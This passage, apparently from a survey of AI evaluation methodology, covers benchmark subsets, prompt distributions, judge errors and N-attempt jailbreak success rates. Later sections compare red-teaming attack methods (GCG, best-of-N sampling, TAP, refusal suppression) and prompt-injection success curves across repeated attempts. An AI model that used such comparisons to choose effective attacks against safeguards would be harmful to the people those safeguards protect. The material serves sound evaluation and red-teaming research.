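Selection methods learn from models that already exist, but evaluators mostly want to test new ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, examined this problem with 11 methods and 19 benchmarks. They first split the models at random into source models and models to be tested. Then they used the weakest 50% as source models and tested the strongest 30%. The average errors with 50 questions, in percentage points, were:

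| Method | Random split | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random questions, regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| tinyBenchmarks (gp-IRT) | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Regression on random questions beat most of the careful selection methods when the new models came from the same group as the models used to fit it, so learning to predict the full score mattered more than choosing the questions. But when the new models were stronger than those used to fit it, its error was nearly three times that of a plain average.

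Only AIPW, short for augmented inverse propensity weighting, beat the plain average on stronger models. It also starts from a random sample, of n questions out of N. For each new model, it learns to predict the answers from those of the source models, then estimates the full score as

average on the sample + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction for the other questions − average prediction for the sample).

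Suppose a model gets 70% on a sample of 50 from 10,000 questions, and its average predicted score is 55% on those 50 but 60% on the rest. The sampled questions appear to be harder than the others, so AIPW raises the estimate to about 75%. If the predictions are useless, the two averages should be similar and the correction small, which protects AIPW from the worst errors. But on stronger models, its gain over a plain average fell from 12.6% with 50 questions to 2.3% with 200.

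Zhang and colleagues measured errors in scores. An error that all the new models share doesn't change their order, but the order can change if the new models differ from each other in ways the old ones didn't.

Suppose every source model fails the same 40 questions of a 100-question benchmark. Their results can't distinguish these questions, so a clustering method keeps one of them and gives it a weight of 40. Two new models do equally well on the other 60 questions, but A solves 24 of the 40 and B solves 16, so A leads by 8 points on the full benchmark. If the method picks one of the 40 at random, and whether A solves a question is unrelated to whether B does, A leads by 40 points 36% of the time, B leads by 40 points 16% of the time, and they tie otherwise. Retesting the models on the same subset repeats any error in their ranking.

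There is less evidence about the ranking of new models than about their scores. Yauney and colleagues split their models at random, which favours methods that learn from earlier results, so Anchor Points' advantage with 10 questions may not hold for a new generation of models. Bowyer and colleagues found that AIPW did best when they predicted the results of stronger models from those of weaker ones. When they held out whole families of models instead, their own method generally remained the best, but by a smaller margin. They advise against using their chosen subsets for models much better or worse than the source models, because such models may pass or fail every question in the subset.

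BestRand depends less on old results because it uses them only to choose between random subsets, and scores new models with a plain average. When Ling and colleagues used older models' results to choose subsets and then tested newer models, BestRand's average error was 1.73 points, compared with 2.01 for random questions, 2.27 for tinyBenchmarks and 8.23 for Anchor Points.

### Agents and audio models

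Testing agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, is expensive, so running only a small subset of the tasks can save a lot of money. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, built 240 teamwork tasks and ran 19 models on them, six of them at two levels of reasoning effort. They then looked for the 40 tasks, five for each of eight aspects of teamwork, that best reproduced the full scores.

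The ranking of the 25 configurations on these 40 tasks had a τ of 0.94 with the full ranking, but the researchers had used the same 25 results to choose the tasks. When they chose tasks with half of the configurations and ranked the other half, τ fell to 0.89, while random subsets with the same balance between aspects reached 0.88. With 12 or 13 configurations in the test half, either figure means about four or five pairs were in the wrong order. The average error in scores was 3.3 points for chosen tasks and 3.5 for random ones. This test may still slightly favor the chosen tasks, because two settings of the same model could be in different halves.

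The panel's full scores also ranged widely, from 19.1 to 82.2. At default effort, the top three models were Gemini 4 Argon at 76.6, GPT-6 Astra at 76.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol at 74.5. A subset with typical errors of more than 3 points can't reliably order these three, however high its τ over the whole panel. The full set of tasks can't reliably separate the top two either, because each score has a margin of 3.5 points.

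Random subsets also did well in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which combined several agent benchmarks. Fifteen random tasks from each benchmark gave an average Spearman correlation of 0.932 with the full ranking and cut the estimated cost by 82%. With thirty tasks, the correlation was 0.976.

Developers who test successive versions of one product have to compare scores that are closer together. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) followed one agent through such changes and tested subset methods on 287 later runs of a benchmark with about 520 questions. With 10 questions, random subsets misestimated the pass rate by 10.5 points on average, and the best deliberately chosen subset by 6.2. With 200 questions, the error of random choice was 1.8 points, lower than that of every method that used clustering. Choosing questions by difficulty did slightly better, with an error of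 1.4 points. Even that error is larger than a one-point improvement between versions, though part of it may cancel when both versions answer the same questions.

Chosen subsets had a clearer advantage in a test of audio models. In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) ran 18 models on about 16,000 items from 40 tasks, including speech recognition and dialogue. In each trial they used 12 models to choose a subset of items and the other six to test the subset. The table shows the average correlation between scores on the subset and on the full benchmark.

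| Method | 10 items | 50 items | 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced between tasks | 0.559 | 0.856 | 0.959 |
| Anchor Points | 0.797 | 0.907 | 0.952 |
| Clustering by sound, meaning and model scores | 0.651 | 0.934 | 0.977 |
| Items on which models differ most | 0.525 | 0.716 | 0.804 |

These are Pearson correlations, which measure how close the two sets of scores are to a straight line, so they don't give the share of pairs in the right order. The best method reached a correlation of 0.90 with 32 items, while random selection needed 83. Using fewer items matters for audio, which the researchers say takes 10 to 100 times as many tokens as text.

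Choosing the items on which models differ most did worse than choosing items at random at every subset size in the table. This method ignores which task an item comes from, so it may have filled the subset with items from only a few tasks, while the full score gives all 40 tasks equal weight.

Gan and colleagues also asked people to talk to seven of the models and rate them. The chosen subsets and the full benchmark both had a correlation of only about 0.85 with these ratings. For a developer who cares about users' satisfaction, using the benchmark in place of user ratings may therefore cause more error than cutting it to 50 items.

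### Sampling whole datasets

Some benchmarks average results over many datasets, and evaluators save money by leaving out whole datasets. Each dataset is then effectively one test case, and adding more questions to it does not make up for the datasets left out. Suppose model A leads model B by an average of 2 points over 112 datasets, and the standard deviation of its lead across datasets is 5 points. A would then lead in about 82% of random samples of five datasets and about 98% of random samples of 20.

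*Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (Gusev and Zaytsev, 2026) compared ways to choose the datasets. It described each dataset by features such as its size and statistical properties and didn't use any model's results, which avoids learning from outdated models. One simple method, farthest-first selection, starts with the dataset least like the average and keeps adding whichever dataset is least like those already chosen.

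On 112 datasets for classifying time series, such as sensor readings, the best method for selecting datasets used five of them to produce a ranking that had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking. Several methods also beat random choice on 57 language tasks. The full ranking averages each model's rank across all the datasets, so adding another model can change it, as with a win rate.

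On 30 recommender datasets, however, choosing datasets by their features was only slightly better than choosing them at random, and the difference was usually not statistically significant. Gusev and Zaytsev found that the success of this method depended on how well the features described the datasets and on the scale of the benchmark. Features can help only if model rankings are similar on datasets with similar features, and a developer can't confirm this without running some models on all the datasets.

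## The choice of prompt distribution and judge

The calculations for random samples of questions assumed that the evaluator can draw from the population of interest. This is easy for a recommender, whose catalogue is a list, but no such list of prompts exists. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), there are 100,000^100, or 10^500, sequences of 100 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Even if 10^200 of them made sense, a uniform draw would find one only once in 10^300 attempts on average. A model's replies to the gibberish would not show how well it serves its users.

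The evaluator therefore has to choose a target distribution. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) requires, separately from sample size, that the test inputs represent those the model will receive in deployment. A very large sample from the wrong distribution gives a precise estimate of the model's performance on that distribution, which may differ from its performance in deployment.

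### When the mix of prompts decides the order

Suppose model A scores 90% on coding prompts and 60% on medical ones, while model B scores 80% and 75%. If a share c of use is coding and the rest is medical, A's overall score is 60 + 30c and B's is 75 + 5c, so A leads only if coding makes up more than 60% of use.

| Share of coding prompts | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 69% | 76.5% |
| 60% | 78% | 78% |
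| 80% | 84% | 79% |

Two evaluators could each draw a million prompts, one from a programming forum and the other from a hospital, and report different winners without either making an error.

With more classes of prompts, A's overall lead is the sum of w·g over the classes, where w is a class's share of use and g is A's lead within it. B never overtakes A under any weighting of the classes exactly when A is at least as good as B in every class. If B is better in some class, B leads when all the prompts come from that class.

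An evaluator seldom needs a ranking that holds for every possible mix of uses. In this example, A leads by 10 points in coding and trails by 15 in medicine, so each percentage point of use that moves from medicine to coding raises A's overall lead by 0.25 points. At 80% coding, A leads by 5 points, and it stays ahead unless the estimate of coding's share is at least 20 percentage points too high.

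The condition also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the prompts. A could lead on coding overall but trail on database queries, so a change in the mix of coding prompts could reverse the order. If every question were its own class, A would have to correctly answer every question that B does, which is rare for real pairs of models.

### How far real rankings move

Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, reweighted the prompts of four benchmarks. Some weightings, based on groups of prompts on which models tended to succeed and fail together, moved models by up to five places in the ranking. They also tried 100,000 sets of random weights. The top two models on ANLI, a test of logical inference, changed places in about half of these sets, but practically no pair of models changed places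 on CNN/Daily Mail, a test of summarization.

The ANLI result is weaker evidence than it looks. Giving 1,200 prompts uniformly random weights changes a score about as much as drawing a new sample of 1,200 prompts would, and statisticians use the same method, the Bayesian bootstrap, to measure sampling error. Two models that swap places half the time under these weights are tied. The experiment is little evidence of how the models would rank if the prompts came from a different kind of use.

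*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) labels the questions of 54 benchmarks by subject and skill. Among 15 open-weight models, 29.5% of pairs switched order between the science questions and the art and sports questions, so Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.41. General benchmarks differ widely in their mix of subjects. Humanities and social science make up more than half of MMLU but 25.5% of the prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

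Realistic changes in the mix of questions had smaller effects than switching from one subject to another. The researchers drew sets of 1,000 questions at random, balanced by subject, in the proportions of Chatbot Arena, and in the proportions of MixEval, another general benchmark. A model's average accuracy differed by 3.4 points between the four mixtures, and the models stayed in roughly the same order. When the researchers built a test for a legal chatbot, the top two models from the balanced test swapped places.

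The weights can also have little effect on the order, as they do when the better models are better at nearly everything. *BankerToolBench* (2026) tests agents on investment banking tasks and grades them against weighted criteria. Changing the weights never moved a model by more than one place, and τ never fell below 0.944, its value when one pair among nine models is swapped.

### Drawing prompts from real use

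A target distribution taken from logs of real conversations reflects the people who produced those logs. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models, cast on Chatbot Arena (by then renamed LMArena). About 30% of visitors' prompts concerned programming and AI. Over 1,000 were bare greetings such as "hi there", and in 205 the visitor asked how many r's are in "strawberry", a question people use to test chatbots rather than to learn the answer.

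Jung and colleagues sorted the prompts into 53 categories and ranked the models in each. The Spearman correlation with the overall ranking was above 0.93 for home maintenance but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of Anthropic's eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. A company that chose from the overall top 20 to clean up its spreadsheets would have missed all three. Rankings in small categories are noisier, so part of the low correlation may be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why three related models each rose 15 places or more.

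Jung and colleagues respond with a tool that lets users select categories and set their own weights. The person who knows the intended use can then choose the distribution, and no new tests are needed as long as the leaderboard publishes its results by category. The tool can't add kinds of prompts that the site's visitors never typed.

Even a company that samples its own logs has to decide what to sample. Drawing conversations at random gives heavy users more influence than drawing users at random and then taking one conversation from each. If heavy users mostly write code and occasional users mostly ask about their health, a model that is better at code could win on the first sample, and a model that is better at health questions could win on the second.

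### "Harmful" prompts that were harmless

For safety tests, the target distribution consists of requests that a model should refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues checked whether the prompts in a published test fit that description. The test had 160 prompts, ten in each of 16 categories, that were supposed to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Without any attack, the models tested complied with 31% to 52% of the prompts overall, and with 80% to 94% in some categories.

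One of the prompts in the adult content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which the policies don't forbid on any reasonable reading. The audit then compared the ten prompts on political activities with the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. Complying would clearly violate the policy for only one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. Many asked whether the model *could* do something, such as help to build a lobbying system, without giving it enough detail to do it. The original study had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented them as a failure to enforce the ban on political uses.

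Such prompts can reverse a safety ranking. In a test where half the prompts are actually harmless, a model X that answers 90% of the harmless prompts and 5% of the harmful ones has an attack success rate of 47.5%. A model Y that answers 40% of the harmless prompts and 20% of the harmful ones has a rate of 30%. Y looks safer although it complies with harmful requests four times as often. Adding more prompts in the same mix would only increase confidence in the wrong ranking.

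Comparing kinds of harm raises a related difficulty. If a model fails on more of the prompts about crime than of those about hate speech, the crime prompts may just be harder to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues consider the comparison reasonable if both sets of prompts come from what users ask a deployed system. The comparison would then show how often each kind of failure occurs in ordinary use, but not how well the system holds up against an attacker who chooses prompts because they work.

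### One question, many wordings

A target distribution also covers how people phrase their requests. A benchmark usually has one version of each question, and rewording it can change a model's answer even though the right answer stays the same. In an example from *The Wording Effect* (2026), the model Phi-4 replied that it didn't have enough information after the sentences in a problem about the thickness of four books were rearranged.

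If such changes hit questions independently, they are one more source of noise and average out over a long test. A template that the evaluator applies to every question is different, because the whole test then contains a single draw from the possible templates. If the evaluator uses T templates and n questions, the variance of the measured difference between two models is roughly

(variance between templates)/T + (variance between questions)/n.

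Suppose model A leads model B by an average of 2 points over all reasonable prompt templates, and the lead has a standard deviation of 2 points across templates. With one randomly chosen template and unlimited questions, B comes out ahead 16% of the time. Averaging over ten randomly chosen templates reduces that chance to below 0.1%.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the prompts of standard benchmarks without changing their meaning. A single type of alteration changed the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. That figure includes even a swap of two neighbouring models, which leaves a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the original order. Adding spaces around punctuation or splitting words gave average correlations of 0.87 to 0.91. Surrounding the prompt with quotation marks or line breaks gave lower correlations, of 0.63 to 0.67, because some models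 were much more sensitive than others. The worst padding lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B by an average of 21.6 points but that of the larger Qwen 3 32B by only 5.4. Each model ran only once per condition, so some of the smaller changes may come from randomness in its answers.

Typos and similar changes to words also lowered the scores of newer commercial models, by up to 9.3 points on average for GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, and up to 6.5 for Claude Opus 4.5. Whether those losses should count depends on the target distribution, since many real users make typos but few put line breaks and quotation marks around every question.

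*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models under three versions of the instructions. The average τ between the overall rankings was 0.68, equivalent to about 17 of the 105 pairs of models being in opposite orders. One model moved seven places, but scores in the middle of the table were so close that a change of 0.01 to 0.02 could move a model several places. The best and worst groups stayed the same.

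Developers can also choose wording that favours their model. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested several embedding models, giving each in turn its best instructions and the others their worst or default ones. Every model could reach first place this way, including the one that ranked last under the default instructions. This is an upper limit, because no public leaderboard lets a developer control its rivals' prompts. When the other models kept their default prompts, one model still rose from fifth to third by using its best prompt.

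### The judge's errors

Software can check a multiple-choice answer, but a longer reply needs a judge to decide whether it is good or harmful. Kaur points out that a measured harm rate therefore depends on the scoring rule as well as the model, so changing the rule changes the rate even if the model stays the same.

Chouldechova and colleagues put this into a formula. Let α be the true share of requests on which a system does something harmful. The judge has a true positive rate (TPR), the share of harmful responses that it flags, and a false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. The expected measured rate is

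TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

If the judge has the same TPR and FPR for every system, this equals FPR + (TPR − FPR)·α, which keeps the order of the systems as long as TPR exceeds FPR. The judge's errors still shrink the gaps between systems. With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, a true gap of 5 points becomes 3, so the evaluator needs more requests to detect it.

The trouble starts when the judge makes different errors on different systems. In the example that Chouldechova and colleagues give, two systems both have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on each. These error rates produce their result:

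| System | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Expected measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.46 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 0.60 |

The judge misses more of A's harmful responses and wrongly flags more of B's harmless ones. Even if B's true rate of harmful responses were only 0.3, B would look less safe than A, because its measured rate would be 0.48. In the table, B is as safe as A, but it looks worse about 98% of the time with 100 independent requests per system, and almost always with 1,000. A larger sample makes the measured rates more precise but doesn't change the judge's TPR and FPR, just as testing more users doesn't undo the effect of sampling negatives.

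Judges make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack study in which two judges often mistook a cautious answering style unique to Claude 2.1 for compliance. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge reversed the order, giving 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Human judges also make mistakes. Jung and colleagues looked at votes on mathematics prompts from LMArena. When one answer was right and the other wrong, voters who picked a winner chose the right answer only 74% of the time. When both answers were right, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time, probably because of style. A model that presents its wrong answers attractively can therefore gain on one that is more often correct.

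### Eight judges on the same responses

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. The study then applied eight automated judges from these papers to the same set of responses from two older models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Each model was given 520 harmful requests under two attacks. One attack, GCG, adds a computer-optimized string of characters to the request, and the other edits the model to suppress refusals.

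One of the researchers also labelled all 1,040 responses to GCG by hand and found little difference between the models, with success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. Six of the eight judges also put them within a point of each other. The other two disagreed about which model was more robust. The published totals imply these counts, with the hand labels as the truth:

| | Harmful responses flagged | Harmless responses flagged | Measured rate |
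|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, Llama 2 | 17 of 22 | 6 of 498 | 4.4% |
| HarmBench classifier, Llama 3 | 10 of 26 | 0 of 494 | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation, Llama 2 | 7 of 22 | 11 of 498 | 3.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation, Llama 3 | 6 of 26 | 34 of 494 | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier made Llama 3 look safer by missing most of its harmful responses, largely fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation made it look less safe by flagging refusals, mostly ones that mentioned bombs or weapons. It wrongly flagged only about 7% of Llama 3's harmless responses, but because so few attacks truly succeeded, these false positives outnumbered all the truly harmful responses.

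Only the OpenAI Moderation difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and another annotator might have labelled some responses differently. The judges also disagree partly because they define harm differently. Simple word matching counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, even an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla in response to a request for fake news. Under all eight judges, suppressing refusals beat GCG by 58 to 91 points. As with small samples of questions, only large gaps held up.

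Rewording the judge's instructions can change the ranking too. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 12 versions of the instructions that shared one definition of harm, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the same responses from six models each time. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, but it was always the least safe model. The average τ between versions was 0.89, which means that two versions disagreed, on average, about the order of fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models. Most disagreements were in the middle of the ranking. GLM-5, for example, had a higher harmful rate than Sonnet under one version (7.9% against 5.8%) and a lower one under another (15.0% against 16.8%). Copyright requests made up a quarter of the test and were by far the most sensitive to wording, so a test with a smaller share of them would have depended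 less on the judge's instructions.

The same happens when judges grade quality. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), paraphrasing the judge's instructions left the order of models unchanged on MT-Bench, a set of conversations, but changed it greatly on the reading test SQuAD v2, where τ averaged 0.18. Each task had just 100 samples, so models with similar scores would easily change order. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) varied the judge's instructions in Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares two answers. Most of the changed verdicts moved into or out of a tie. Rerunning the default judge reversed the winner on 2.0% of prompts, and adding a set of criteria reversed it 3.3 percentage points more often than reruns did.

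### Correcting for the judge

An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates for each model can solve the formula for the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

Finding those rates requires hand-labelled responses from every model in the comparison, because the judge's overall accuracy isn't enough. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and correcting for large differences.

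The correction is imprecise when harmful responses are rare. Wan and colleagues' 520 labels for Llama 3 included only 26 harmful responses, and the HarmBench classifier caught 10 of them, which gives a TPR of 38% with a 95% interval from 22% to 57%. Dividing the measured rate of 1.9% by this TPR gives a true rate of 5%, but the interval allows anything from about 3% to 9%. That range is far wider than the 0.8-point difference between the two models. More hand labels would narrow it, provided that the labellers apply the same definition of harm.

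## Attack success after one attempt and after many

Someone who wants a harmful answer from a language model can keep asking, so red teams often report the N-attempt success rate, the share of requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability q, the request succeeds within N attempts with probability

1 − (1 − q)^N.

The number of attempts affects attack success much as the number of sampled negatives affects recommender tests. The right item ranks first among m sampled negatives with probability (1 − p)^m, where p is the chance that one negative ranks above it. A model withstands N attempts with probability (1 − q)^N, where q is the chance that one attempt succeeds. Changing m or N can therefore change the order of two models. A recommender's catalogue has a fixed size, which gives a natural standard for m. Attack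 attempts have no such limit, so the evaluator has to choose an N that matches the attackers the model is likely to face.

### Two models that change places

Suppose every attempt against model A succeeds with probability 0.01, whatever the request. Model B is vulnerable to only 5% of requests, but on those each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5. Their success rates are:

| Attempts per request | A | B |
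|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 5% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 5% |

A looks safer with up to four attempts per request, and B looks safer with five or more. Even a million requests, tried once each, would show very precisely that A has the lower one-attempt success rate, but not which model is safer after 100 attempts. Trying only 100 requests 100 times each would easily show that B is, with standard errors of about 5 percentage points for A's success rate and 2 for B's.

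With one attempt, the success rate is the average of q over all requests. As the number of attempts N grows, the rate approaches the share of requests with q above zero. A has the lower average, but B has far fewer requests that can succeed. A company should prefer A if it is worried about people who ask once and give up, and B if it expects automated attacks.

The dominance condition for recommenders also applies here, with each model's values of q sorted from highest to lowest. If one model's value is no higher than the other's at every position, its attack success rate is no higher for any N, because 1 − (1 − q)^N rises with q. A and B don't meet this condition because B's values are higher for the top 5% of requests and A's are higher for the rest.

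We can tell little from one-attempt rates about whether two models' lists cross. A model with a one-attempt rate of 1% has a 100-attempt rate of 1% if one request in a hundred always succeeds and the others never do, but 63% if every request has the same 1% chance on each attempt. For a one-attempt rate of 2.5%, the 100-attempt rate can be anything from 2.5% to 92%.

### How many attempts an estimate needs

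The expression 1 − (1 − q)^N is a polynomial of degree N in q. By Kolmogorov's criterion, which also limits what sampled negatives can estimate, n attempts give unbiased estimates only of polynomials of degree n or less. An evaluator who makes fewer than N attempts per request therefore can't estimate the N-attempt rate without bias, unless they assume something about how q is distributed. Even with unlimited requests, an evaluator who makes n attempts at each can learn only the averages of q, q² and so on up to qⁿ, and two models can match on all of these but differ in their N-attempt rates.

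If n is at least N, there is a simple unbiased estimator. When c of the n attempts at a request succeed, its value is

1 − C(n − c, N)/C(n, N),

where C(n − c, N) is zero if n − c is smaller than N. This is the probability that N attempts picked at random from the n include at least one success. If one of ten attempts succeeded, for example, the estimate for five attempts is 1 − 126/252, or 50%. The evaluator then averages over requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, trace the estimator to work by Chen and colleagues on code generation, where a success is a program that works.

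A more obvious method is to estimate q as c/n and put that into the formula. It works for any N but gives rates that are too low on average. For example, if a request has q = 0.01 and the evaluator uses 100 attempts to predict the probability of at least one success in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 succeeds, which makes the predicted probability zero. The average prediction is about 63%, while the true probability is over 99.9%.

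Stopping at the first success can cause the opposite error. If the evaluator keeps trying until an attempt succeeds and then estimates q as one divided by the number of attempts, the estimate for this request averages 4.7% instead of 1%. Recording whether each request had succeeded by the Nth attempt avoids the problem.

All these formulas assume independent attempts with a constant q. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that they may not describe attacks that adapt to earlier responses. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) says that near-duplicate, independently varied and adaptive attempts produce different curves, and asks researchers to report how varied the attempts were and what happened after an early success. Judge errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge independently flags 1% of harmless responses as harmful, a perfectly safe model would have a measured attack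 success rate of 63% after 100 attempts, the same as model A.

### One attempt against the best of 392

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that gave two attack methods different numbers of attempts per request. Huang and colleagues had reported that their new method succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for an established method. For the established method, they judged one final response per request. For the new one, they generated 392 responses per request, eight under each of 49 configurations of the model, and a scoring program picked the most promising one for the judge.

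If each response had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent responses would succeed 98% of the time. The difference between 89% and 31% therefore doesn't show which method works better per attempt, or which would succeed more often if both had 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest also scoring the established method on its best result out of 392, since it produces 500 candidate prompts as it runs.

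They then repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models, with 49 responses per request under each configuration. The one-attempt rate stayed near 20% under most configurations, but the 49-attempt rate rose as the configuration made the model's answers more random. As an extreme example of how this can happen, if 20% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the rate is 20% after either one attempt or 49. If every request has a q of 0.2, the rate is 20% after one attempt and almost 100% after 49. In the experiment, q fell for many requests, but for more requests it rose from practically zero to slightly above zero, and those small probabilities add up over 49 attempts.

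This makes plain repetition a strong baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled Llama 2 7B Chat's answers 50 times, without any attack method, on the 160 requests they had audited, many of which were harmless. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The original study had reported 31% for one attempt without an attack, and 88% for the best of its 17 attack methods, which had about 50 attempts. The settings and the judge were not identical, so repetition may not explain all of the rise from 31% to 83%. But the result suggests that much of the attack methods' apparent advantage came from counting the best of 50 attempts.

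### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

An evaluator who can't make N attempts per request has to assume a model of how q varies. Assuming that q is constant works badly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks that hide instructions in the text a model reads succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. With a constant q of 4.7%, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. So either some test cases are much harder than others, or the repeated attempts were not independent.

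Feng and colleagues assume that q follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b. Its density is proportional to q^(a−1)(1 − q)^(b−1), and its mean, the one-attempt rate, is a/(a + b). Averaging (1 − q)^N over this distribution gives the share of requests that have not succeeded after N attempts:

Γ(a + b)Γ(b + N) / (Γ(b)Γ(a + b + N)),

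where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N this is close to cN^(−a), with c = Γ(a + b)/Γ(b), so the N-attempt rate approaches

1 − cN^(−a).

The hardest requests determine the exponent. After N attempts, the requests that have not yet succeeded are mostly those with q below about 1/N. The share of requests with q below a small value x is proportional to x^a, so the share that has not succeeded falls in proportion to N^(−a). Ten times as many attempts reduce that share by only 29% if a is 0.15, but by 85% if a is 0.81.

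If two models follow the law, the one with the larger a will have the higher attack success rate after enough attempts, even if its one-attempt rate is much lower.

To predict the share of requests that will still be unsuccessful after N attempts, Feng and colleagues count the successes among n attempts at each request and find the a and b that make those counts most likely. They then multiply the share still unsuccessful after n attempts by (n/N)^a. For example, the unsuccessful share for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 66.4% after ten attempts to 37% after 100, a factor of 0.56, which corresponds to an a of about 0.25. If the same law held for another tenfold increase, about 21% would remain unsuccessful after 1,000 attempts, a success rate of 79%.

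Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods, two tested models and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts at each request to establish the true rates, then used 100 of those attempts to predict the success rate after 1,000. The average error across the 12 combinations was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the method that puts c/n into the formula.

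The beta method's smaller error did not produce a better ranking of the two models. There were six comparisons between them, one for each pairing of attack method and judge. The c/n method ordered the models correctly in all six and the beta method in five, missing only a near tie of 88.6% and 88.0%. The c/n method underestimates attack success on both models, and much of that error cancels when they are compared. Six comparisons are too few to say which method ranks models better.

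The beta method has other limits. The distribution fitted the data acceptably in only nine of the 12 combinations. It also implies that every request will eventually succeed, which would be badly wrong for model B, where 95% of requests never do. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of requests has a q of exactly zero, so that the rate levels off at 1 − π. But 100 failures aren't enough to distinguish a q of zero from a q of 0.001, and a request with a q of 0.001 has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. The remaining errors were more often underestimates than overestimates. The evidence comes from one set of requests and two models, neither among the most heavily protected.

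When the assumption holds, it saves a lot of testing. In a calculation with a budget of 10,000 attempts, making about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests gave the most precise estimate of a. The unbiased estimator for 1,000 attempts would use the same budget on ten requests.

### Attack methods change places

Most documented reversals are between attack methods. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, BoN succeeded less often than ADV-LLM after one attempt but overtook it at 15. By 1,000 attempts, BoN had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests and ADV-LLM on 75.2%, as measured by the HarmBench classifier.

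He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, gave 11 attack methods the same maximum number of calls to the tested model. On 200 requests to Llama 3.1 8B, BoN and a method called TAP had these success rates:

| Calls per request | TAP | BoN |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.5% | 43.5% |
| 100 | 91.5% | 96.0% |

TAP leads by 34 requests after five calls, while BoN leads by nine after 100, so the evidence that TAP loses its lead is stronger than the evidence that BoN ends up ahead. TAP's attempts depend on one another, so 1 − (1 − q)^N doesn't describe its curve, but which method looks better still depends on whether they are compared after five calls or after 100.

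Some of the other methods have a fixed list of five or eight prompts, so their success rates can't rise any further once the list runs out. One of these succeeded on 62% of requests with a single prompt and stayed ahead of BoN for the first ten calls. BoN and a method called Rainbow Teaming both reached 96.0% on Llama 3.1 8B, but BoN used an average of 27.4 calls per request and Rainbow Teaming used 17.9. For this reason, He and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of success against calls. They also count calls to any model that helps write the prompts, because a method can make fewer calls to the tested model by making more calls to these helper models.

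An evaluator can also require all k trials to succeed, instead of just one in N. The probability is then q^k, which favours model A at every k. At k = 2, for example, A's rate falls to 0.01% while B's is still 1.25%. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) applied such a rule to repeated verdicts from automated judges. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 points but kept the order of the attack methods. The whole drop came from randomness in the judges and disappeared when they gave the same verdict every time. The evaluation used only ten prompts, so it would have missed small changes in order.

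### Do tested models change places?

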